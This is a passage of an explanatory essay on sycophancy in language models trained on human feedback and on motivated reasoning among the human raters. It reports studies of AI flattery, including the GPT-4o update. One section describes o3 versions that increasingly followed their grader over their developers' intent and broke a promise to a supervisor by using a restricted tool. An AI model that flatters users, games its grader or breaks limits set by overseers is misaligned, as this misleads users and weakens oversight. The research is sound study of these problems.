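Later work suggests the lean is smaller and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three large sets of human comparisons. They also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The three sets were HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request; Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public voted on answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators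 from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Lean towards agreement, valid factual claims | Lean towards agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

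When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since a good answer to a correct claim usually agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the most worrying, because voters rewarded agreement when the user needed to hear an objection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even the harmless cases carry some risk, because a reward model trained mostly on conversations where the user was right may learn that agreement is good in general.

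Something similar happens with other features, such as jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these comparisons, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4 per cent of the pairs where only one answer used it. The researchers then rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and compared which version people and the reward models preferred. For jargon, the reward models' preference differed from that of the majority of people more than half the time.

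Across the five features in the study, answers with more of a feature tended to get higher ratings from a reward model (a correlation of +0.36) but slightly lower ratings from people (−0.12). A reward model can therefore favor features that its raters did not. Perhaps expert answers in the training data contained more jargon and people chose them for their expertise, which a reward model can't easily separate from the vocabulary.

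Flattery was an exception. The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. The AI judges in the study preferred them 75 to 85 per cent of the time, so replacing human raters with AI ones could easily make sycophancy worse.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to show the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models had already favoured flattery slightly less than people did and the extra training widened the gap.

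### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

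OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Anyone who relied on the average of those users' ratings would have made the same choice, and a larger sample would only have made them more confident in it.

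The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because OpenAI changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But the case is consistent with the arithmetic, in which a modest bias has more effect when there is less to counteract it.

### Do users see through flattery?

If people notice when a chatbot is flattering them, they could rate it lower, and their feedback would limit the flattery. The closest evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 participants made decisions about topics such as investments, donations and public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with a version told to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody.

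The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected them to move apart. The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points and brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

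Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, but don't fully adjust when a chatbot flatters more than usual. This is only indirect evidence that people recognise the flattery, because someone can discount advice without knowing what is wrong with it.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that people reward agreement only up to a point. The worked example adds a fixed 1.5 points for agreement however fawning the answer, but real users may reward mild validation and penalise anything stronger. Training on their ratings would then push a model only up to the level of flattery they like best, which might still be too much for someone with a false belief.

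### Sycophancy from other stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the explanation that blames raters. It tested three open models at each stage of their training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

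Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in another four and made no difference in one. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For example, the model Tülu 3 scored 72.1 per cent on the opinion test before supervised training, 84.8 after it and 92.0 after preference training.

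The small rises in sycophancy after preference training are weaker evidence than they look that raters aren't responsible for it, because a model that already agrees 92 per cent of the time has little room to agree more. The reward that raised agreement from 50 to 88 per cent in the worked example would raise it only from 92 to 99. The falls are better evidence, because in those cases preference training made the model less sycophantic on the test. It is also hard to tell where the sycophancy in the supervised examples came from. OpenAI notes that existing models write some of its examples, and those models may have learned to flatter from people's ratings.

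Removing suspect comparisons may not help much either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied one of the same model families, OLMo 3, and found that sycophancy rose during preference training even when the comparisons had nothing to do with agreeing with users. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples had little effect, although the same filtering worked well against other unwanted behaviour. Sycophancy rose less than half as much when the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with the rejected ones. The sycophancy seems to have come from the model that wrote the answers, and judging individual pairs more carefully would not have revealed it.

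Some sycophancy appears only when people use the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Rater error didn't cause this increase, so correcting feedback wouldn't address the cause.

### How sycophantic are current models?

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models in September 2026. A simulated user talked to each model for ten turns and pressed it to give the answer the user wanted. Failure rates on the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates overstate sycophancy in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

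They also measured coldness, meaning that a model ignored or distorted what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode their choices. Different instructions changed both rates a great deal:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
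| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | at most 1.8% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A sentence or two about accuracy wouldn't help a model that didn't know the accurate answer, so most of these failures are matters of disposition. The rise in coldness is a warning to anyone who treats a preference for agreeable answers as pure error. Some of what raters reward in those answers is probably kindness, and a crude penalty on agreement could remove both. (Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced instructions against their own scoring rules, so those results may not carry over to other tests.)

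Sycophancy doesn't seem to be growing steadily. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), 17 models reversed their stance on between 5.3 and 55.7 per cent of topics. The more capable models did so less, whereas earlier studies found larger models more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend among 102 models from 17 companies. If preference training always amplified raters' bias toward sycophantic answers, sycophancy should have kept rising as companies trained more, although developers have presumably been working to reduce it.

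### Learning more than the labels contain

A model can also do better than the people or systems that labelled its data. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed the weaker ones. A capable model may already have learned a good deal about what correct answers look like, and flawed labels can be enough to train it to give them.

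Training on flawed feedback shrinks errors most when the errors are hard to imitate. If raters' mistakes follow a simple rule, such as "prefer the answer that agrees with the user", a capable model can learn the rule as easily as the truth. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be especially easy for future models to imitate, because those models will have learned so much about how people behave.

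How long a model trains may affect which of the two it learns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They tested whether the model was pursuing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the process that scores its answers, would reward. These goals normally lead to the same behaviour, so watching the model doesn't show which one it is pursuing.

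The researchers trained copies of the model on two sets of invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
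|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. On coding tasks where the only conflict was about style, the model also followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though this trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

The result from Højmark and colleagues bears on what averaging can achieve, although they did not study human raters and the model versions they tested lacked the further training that companies give finished models. A model that has learned to give true answers might correct a rater's mistake, but one that has learned to match the rater's verdict will reproduce the mistake even when it could produce the right answer, and will do so more reliably as it gets better at predicting raters.

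### Feedback that a machine can check

An automatic check of code or mathematics gives no extra reward for agreeing with the user. If it rewards wrong answers, someone specified it incorrectly, and a developer can look for the mistake and fix it.

Removing human bias from part of the training doesn't remove sycophancy from the model, however. Two of the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested went through a final stage of this kind:

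| Test | OLMo 3, before and after | Tülu 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Sycophancy rose in five of the six cases, but by more than 2 points in only two. One possible reason is that checkable tasks rarely involve a user with a belief to defend, so training on them gives the model no practice in disagreeing. The o3 run also shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to attend to its grader.

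A developer could do more by carefully choosing which questions to check. For example, a program could score the traffic figures in an answer, and the toll campaigner could judge only the tone.

### Measuring the lean in a particular dataset

The same kind of training can shrink an error or amplify it, so a developer has to find out which will happen with their data. The key comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, but both are as similar as possible in length, tone and clarity. The developer also needs independent evidence about whether the user's belief is true.

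Using both true and false beliefs lets a developer separate the raters' lean towards agreement from the value they place on accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy is worth 1 and agreement adds 1.5. When the user's belief is false, the agreeable answer leads by 1.5 − 1, or 0.5, and raters choose it 62 per cent of the time. When the belief is true, it leads by 1.5 + 1, or 2.5, and they choose it 92 per cent of the time. The developer can convert those percentages back into leads of 0.5 and 2.5. The average of these leads, 1.5, is the lean towards agreement, and half the difference between them, 1, is the value of accuracy. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the percentages would be accurate to within about 3 points.

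This calculation assumes that β is 1 and that both quantities are the same for true and false beliefs. The second assumption may not hold if people grow more defensive when they are wrong. Some of the 1.5 may also not be error, since raters may sincerely value some of the warmth that comes with agreement.

The developer then has to check what the reward model has learned, because it can exaggerate a feature that people barely favour. To predict whether agreement will rise, the developer can score new mixed pairs and compare the average of e^(λr) for agreeing answers with the average for correcting answers, using the λ planned for the model. The size of the rise also depends on how often the starting model agrees. To test whether the labels are responsible, the developer could train two copies of the model on the same answers, one with the original labels and one with labels corrected from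 the independent evidence. If both become equally sycophantic, the cause is the answers or the training method.

The same pairs could help answer Lambert's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues expect that having the same person do both makes models more sycophantic. A developer could test this by having the toll campaigner and a stranger each compare answers about her toll. If she favours "it worked" much more than the stranger does, her stake in the toll is a likely reason.

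## Is motivated belief a different kind of error?

Suppose the comparison with a stranger shows that the campaigner favours "it worked" because of her stake in the toll. A developer may not be able to correct for this in the same way as other systematic errors, such as a liking for long answers. Motivated beliefs like hers may depend on the same values the developer is trying to learn, and they may persist after someone supplies the correct fact. Raters who support the same cause may also share them, in which case adding more of those raters wouldn't help.

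Psychologists and economists have tested these possibilities, mostly with political questions. They still disagree about how common motivated beliefs are, largely because it is hard to show that a biased answer came from what someone wanted rather than what they already believed.

### How a wish can bend a belief

What people want to be true can affect which information they look for, what they remember and how they judge it. The campaigner might read her group's newsletter and skip the council's traffic report. She might remember the quiet Monday after the toll began and forget the jams in June. She might also check the unwelcome figures for mistakes and accept the welcome ones without checking.

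Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the evidence for each mechanism. People remember welcome information better on average, but the effect is small and varies widely between studies. People also tend to seek out information that suits them, but they sometimes study unwelcome information closely to argue against it. Neither seeking nor avoiding unwelcome information is therefore a clear sign of a motive.

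The evidence for harsher scrutiny is clearer. People accept welcome findings quickly but keep examining unwelcome ones until they find a reason to dismiss them. They may also switch standards, judging a politician they dislike by how politicians should behave and one they like by how other politicians do behave.

Uneven scrutiny can mislead someone even if every flaw she finds is real. Suppose there are ten studies of bridge tolls, five favourable and five unfavourable, and a careful reader could find a serious flaw in two studies from each group. A campaigner who checks only the unfavourable studies is left with five in favour and three against, while a careful reader who checks all ten is left with three of each.

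Theories differ about what the motive is. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, stress loyalty to a group. Being wrong about climate change does an ordinary citizen almost no harm, because one person's vote and shopping don't change the climate. But a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. Kahan and colleagues think this happens only with the few facts that have become signs of group membership, which don't include whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

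According to another theory, people deceive themselves to persuade others more effectively. A third possibility is that the distortion serves no purpose and is a fault in how people process attractive claims.

On any of these theories, people can't believe whatever they like. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people want to seem objective, even to themselves, so they need some evidence for the conclusion they prefer. Enough evidence on the other side may eventually make them give it up. Reality also limits false beliefs that people have to act on. An athlete who overrates herself will soon lose a race, but a rater who compares chatbot answers faces no such test.

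### Comfort against accuracy

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, describe a trade-off that economists use to explain such beliefs. Holding a belief that fits one's identity is pleasant, but straying from the evidence leads to worse decisions. In a simple version, let p be the probability that the evidence supports, and b the probability that the person comes to believe. The person ends up with the b that maximises

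mb − c(b − p)²

where m is how much comfort the belief gives and c is how costly it is to stray from the evidence. (She need not make this calculation consciously.) The best b is where a little more belief adds as much cost as comfort, so m = 2c(b − p), which gives

b = p + m/(2c)

Suppose the traffic records support a probability of only 0.2 that the toll worked. If m = 0.5 and c = 1, the campaigner believes it with probability 0.2 + 0.5/2, or 0.45. Moving from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.005 of comfort and only 0.0001 to the penalty for departing from the evidence. At 0.45, another step would add slightly more penalty than comfort, so she stops there.

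The comfort, m, depends on what she cares about. A stranger with no stake has m = 0 and a belief of 0.2, while an opponent with m = −0.3 has a belief of 0.05. In the Linda problem, by contrast, people make the same mistake whatever they value.

If new records lower p to 0.05, the campaigner's belief falls to 0.30. She has responded fully to the new evidence, but her belief is still 0.25 too high. To shrink that gap, someone would have to make the belief less comforting or increase the penalty for mistakes. With c = 4 and the original records, her belief would be 0.26.

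A learner given only the 0.45 can't distinguish her from someone with no stake who has seen better evidence for the toll.

### Disagreement without bias

That second person illustrates the main rival explanation of apparently motivated beliefs, which is that people can reason properly and still respond differently to the same news because they have different prior beliefs or trust different sources.

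Suppose a supporter of the toll thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it worked, an opponent puts the chance at 20 per cent, and the local newspaper reports that it failed. The opponent expects the paper to be right about tolls 90 per cent of the time. The supporter has seen it get tolls wrong before and expects it to be wrong 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the opponent's estimate falls to 3 per cent and the supporter's rises to 86 per cent. They have moved further apart, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

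They could also start with the same opinion of the paper and end up disagreeing about it. Suppose both think the paper is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or no better than a coin toss. After the report, the supporter's confidence that the paper is reliable falls from 50 to 34 per cent, and the opponent's rises to 60 per cent. So finding that people trust sources that agree with them does not by itself show that they are biased.

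Many experiments have this weakness, because people usually want their beliefs to be true. Asking people about both their beliefs and their wishes partly addresses it. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some of them without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgments. Asking about both doesn't fully separate them, though, since someone may believe a policy works because they support it.

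The difference matters to a developer. If the campaigner only distrusts the council's figures, her stake in the outcome hasn't caused an error that needs correcting, and a source she trusts might change her mind.

### Do skilled reasoners fool themselves more?

Kahan and colleagues tried to separate motive from ability with a puzzle about gun control. They showed people the results of an invented study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the puzzle with these numbers:

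| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Many people compare only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with a ban and 107 without, and conclude that bans increase crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer. For others, they presented the same numbers as results for a skin cream.

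Of the 1,111 American adults who took part, 59 per cent got the answer wrong. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream question. On the gun control question, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among people with weak number skills and about 45 among people with strong skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was unwelcome.

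The finding that motivated reasoning increases with skill has not held up well. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* found motivated reasoning in general but no increase with skill. Kahan objected, in an exchange reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that this study differed from the original in its design, its sample size, and its sample's spread of skill and ideology. If motivated reasoning did generally increase with skill, a developer who hired more capable raters would get more partisan feedback.

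*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) answered that objection with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel and five political topics. Overall, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and this advantage was the same at every level of numerical skill. On gun control, the advantage was 19 points for the less skilled half of participants and only 2 points for the more skilled half, the reverse of the original pattern.

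Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent replication, in Australia, along with six failed replications and three mixed results. *Bayesian or biased?* tested belief updating directly and found that more analytic people came closer to an unbiased benchmark. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* used the same kind of puzzle with 1,114 people and questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

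Skilled raters were more accurate on both welcome and unwelcome answers, so a developer has no good reason to avoid them. But hiring them may not remove the partisan lean. When Stagnaro and colleagues also adjusted for what people already believed about each policy, the advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This suggests that prior beliefs don't fully explain the advantage, although a survey question measures such beliefs imperfectly.

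### News that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler (2020) found a neater way to exclude prior beliefs. He asked people factual questions, such as how many murders per million Americans there were in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that there had been 54 in 2008. Each person gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

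They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and they had to estimate the probability that it was True News. Since they had just said that higher and lower were equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to trust the source more, whatever they believed about murder rates.

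The main analysis covered 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The effect was significant for eight of the nine topics individually, and it was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the results.

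Suppose that, without this bias, people would have rated each message 50 per cent likely to be true. A 9.1-point gap would then arise if each welcome message came with a weak clue that multiplied the odds of its being true by 1.2, and each unwelcome message came with one that divided them by 1.2. This distortion is modest for a single message, but it could add up over hundreds of them.

People also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Their guesses were already wrong in the direction they preferred, so the false messages pointed further in that direction, while the true ones pointed back toward the correct answer. A developer who used such ratings to find reliable sources would do worse than chance.

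Participants didn't seem to foresee any of this. When Thaler asked some of them how much they would pay for a message, they valued political messages no differently from neutral ones. So asking the campaigner whether her loyalty affects her judgment is unlikely to help. Her confidence isn't a safe guide either, because strong partisans were especially likely to be overconfident.

### Thinking about values, and arguing for a side

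If the error depends on values, drawing attention to someone's values might make it worse. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested this in the United States in January 2020. They asked 375 people how likely six factual statements were to be true, such as "All countries benefit economically from the free movement of labor". Another 385 people first said whether they agreed with six related moral statements, such as that people should be allowed to migrate freely.

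The left and the right differed by 0.27 points on a five-point scale of factual belief without the moral questions, and by 0.47 points with them. The overall distribution of beliefs did not change significantly, because the two sides moved in opposite directions.

Having money at stake had no such effect. Another group knew while answering that they would have to divide $3 between themselves and a charity for each cause. They could have doubted the facts behind the cause to make keeping the money easier, but on average they didn't. A chance to influence someone else's donation didn't change stated beliefs either, which is some evidence against the theory that people deceive themselves to persuade others.

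The result about values is suggestive but not conclusive. Barron and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis but not the regression that supported it. They also didn't pay for accurate answers, so people who had just stated their values might have been trying to sound consistent. Either way, a developer who wants accurate judgments about facts should probably not ask raters about their values first.

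Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. Someone who reasons properly should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. If learning which side to favour distorts how people read the facts, it should affect their conclusions more when they learn it before the facts.

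In the first of Little and Nunnari's two experiments, people read about real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported them. Endorsements from their own party affected them more than twice as much as a good reason did, and they found reasons that fitted the endorsement more persuasive. This looks like motivated reasoning, but it made no difference whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reasons, so they may simply have treated the endorsement as useful information. The researchers chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so party loyalty may matter more on issues that divide the parties sharply.

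In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. When they learned it before reading, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Random assignment rules out prior beliefs as the cause, and the larger difference when people knew their side first suggests that knowing it changed how they read. A test of whether people better remembered facts that helped their side was inconclusive.

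These participants had argued for a few minutes for a side they hadn't chosen, whereas the campaigner picked her side and argued for it for months before she read the traffic records. Little and Nunnari's result suggests that her arguing may matter more than her membership of any group, though nobody knows how the effect grows over months.

### Does the right fact remove the error?

Lilley and Wheaton asked people how a fact would change their opinions, then compared the answers with what happened to other people's opinions when they learned the fact. Their experiment had 2,000 American participants and covered nine issues, including climate change, policing and taxes on the rich.

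UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes a study in which participants learned that the two largest cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people, and guessed the rate in the two largest with Republican mayors. One group then learned the true rate, 13.5. A second group considered what they would think if it were 13.5, and a third received no figure. All three groups answered questions such as whether Democratic mayors' policies cause crime.

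People who imagined the fact said they would hold noticeably different opinions. Across the nine issues, people who actually learned the facts held almost the same opinions as those who had learned nothing. The failure to change was greatest when the fact was unwelcome.

The model above doesn't predict this, because in it the campaigner's belief falls by as much as p does. For her to stay at 0.45 when p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, m would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, as if the belief mattered more to her when it was threatened. She might also find fault with the new records, so that p hardly falls.

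There are also less troubling explanations. People may be bad at predicting how much one fact will matter to them, or may want to seem open-minded. The participants who imagined the fact also considered two other possible figures, which could have made them think their answers should vary. None of this easily explains why unwelcome facts had less effect.

Lilley and Wheaton measured opinions that a single fact doesn't settle. Someone can accept the murder figures and still blame Democratic mayors for crime. Purely factual beliefs seem easier to change. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist trained in the theory of motivated reasoning recalls being surprised that beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptics, in study after study of COVID-19 misinformation. Showing the campaigner the records again might therefore persuade her that traffic didn't fall, but not that the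 toll failed, because she could decide that its real purpose was cleaner air.

Committing in advance helped somewhat. People who had already said how a fact would change their answer to a question mostly kept to this after learning that the fact was true. But on a closely related question they hadn't answered beforehand, they resisted almost as much as everyone else. A week later, some resistance had returned even on the first question, though less than on the second.

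### Do like-minded raters share it?

In Thaler's experiment, the direction of the error followed party preference. Once he accounted for party, almost none of the differences between demographic groups could be distinguished from zero. A developer who recruits raters of every age, income and region, but of one political outlook, could therefore still collect errors biased in the same direction.

A fairly small bias can decide a majority vote when the raters share it. Stagnaro and colleagues found a 9.3-point difference in accuracy on factual questions between cases where the right answer suited people and cases where it didn't. Suppose like-minded raters are right 55 per cent of the time when the answer suits them and 45.7 per cent when it doesn't. A majority of 101 such raters would be right 84 per cent of the time when the answer suits them and 19 per cent when it doesn't.

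Shared error isn't unique to motivated belief, since most people get the Linda problem wrong. But motivated errors reverse between opposing sides. If the 101 raters were split about evenly between the sides, the majority would be right about 53 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. This would remove the lean towards one side, but the vote would be hardly better than a coin toss. Mixing raters also doesn't address sycophancy.

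### Belief or cheering?

Some people who give a partisan answer don't believe it. They are cheering for their side, as a fan might tell a pollster that their football team is the best in the country. Researchers can test for this by paying for correct answers, which gives people a reason to say what they believe instead.

In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported two experiments that tested rewards for correct answers to questions such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. In the first, a chance to win a gift card for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55 per cent. In the second, small payments for correct answers shrank it by about 60 per cent. Adding a smaller payment for "don't know" shrank it by about 80 per cent, apparently because many people were aware that they didn't know the answer. In 2023, Steve Rathje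 and colleagues found a smaller effect with political headlines. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party.

We can't conclude that the part of the gap that disappeared was cheering and the rest was belief, because payment also raises the cost of error, which is c in the model. With c = 4 instead of 1, the campaigner's belief falls from 0.45 to 0.26, although she is sincere in both cases. Payment may also make people think harder, or lead them to give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct.

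Small biases can also persist when people are paid for accuracy. Thaler rewarded accurate estimates with a better chance of a $10 bonus, but under his scoring rule, a person who shifted an estimate by 10 points lost only 1 point out of 100 on average. Large displays of loyalty would substantially reduce the chance of a bonus, but small ones would barely affect it, so some of his 9-point gap could still reflect loyalty rather than belief. The experiment on arguing is better evidence of a real change in belief, because someone who only wanted to support their assigned side could have done so just as well after reading the information as before.

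### Testing the campaigner's four possible reasons

Each of the toll campaigner's four possible reasons for choosing answer A predicts a different reaction to at least one test:

| Her reason | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| She liked A's clarity or kindness | Put B's claim in A's style and A's claim in B's | She follows the style and chooses B's claim |
| She misread the records | Show her the same figures for a toll in a distant town | She makes the same mistake there |
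| She was protecting a belief | Show her the same figures for a toll in a distant town | She reads them correctly there but not at home |
| She was supporting her side | After she has read the records, offer to pay for the accurate answer | She switches to B at once |

Swapping the styles is the easiest test, and the developer can run it without knowing whether the toll worked. The distant town is a neutral case, like the skin cream in Kahan and colleagues' experiment. If she misreads both sets of figures but chooses B once someone explains the seasonal dip, the developer can be fairly confident that her error was passive.

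Protecting a belief is harder to separate from cheering, because payment for accuracy can reduce both. Offering the payment only after someone has read the records should help. If she knows that the toll failed, she can change her answer as soon as accuracy pays, but if she has already talked herself into believing in the toll, she should mostly stay with A. An earlier offer might change how she reads the records, so it wouldn't separate the two as well. No experiment described here has compared early and late offers, and a late offer might also prompt a sincere person to think again.

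The distant town would not show that her belief is motivated either. She may know something about her own bridge that the records leave out, such as how bad the roadworks were, and be reasoning properly from it. Thaler's method could rule this out, but it needs many questions. His 9.1-point gap had a standard error of 0.6 points across 7,902 estimates. If one person's estimates vary as much as everyone's did together, it would take about 140 questions to distinguish an average partisan's bias from chance. A developer could ask a panel of campaigners that many questions, but has only one click from this woman.

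All of these tests except the change of style also need a question with a known answer. If the campaigner were choosing between two accounts of whether the toll was fair, the developer could not pay for a correct answer or point out a misreading.

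## Can feedback slanted by ideology be corrected?

One person's ratings are rarely enough to distinguish a motivated belief from an honest mistake. But a developer with ratings from thousands of people can see who tends to disagree with whom, and can use that pattern to give less weight to partisan support without having to determine any individual's motives.

### How much politics changes a rating

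Some of the clearest early evidence comes from toxicity ratings, which developers use to train filters for abusive language. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs.

Raters who were more conservative saw less racism in the racist posts (a correlation of −0.44) and took slightly more offence at the swearing (0.17). Politics was therefore associated with about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings of the racist posts and 3 per cent for the swearing (the squares of the correlations). In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more racist and more offensive.

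A filter may reflect the views of the people who labeled its training data. Scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence is only suggestive. Sap and colleagues note that some researchers had deliberately chosen liberal raters for such work, which may make the labels more uniform but doesn't make them neutral.

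Crowd fact-checking has a partisan pattern too. On Community Notes, users of X write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,202 raters active in 2022. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with how well their viewpoints matched the notes'. This figure probably overstates the effect of politics, because the researchers had to infer the viewpoints from ratings.

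People seem less partisan when they judge chatbots. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports on a study in which over 10,000 Americans judged the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, adds in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest. If ordinary raters behave like this, their feedback on political questions already favours balance to some extent.

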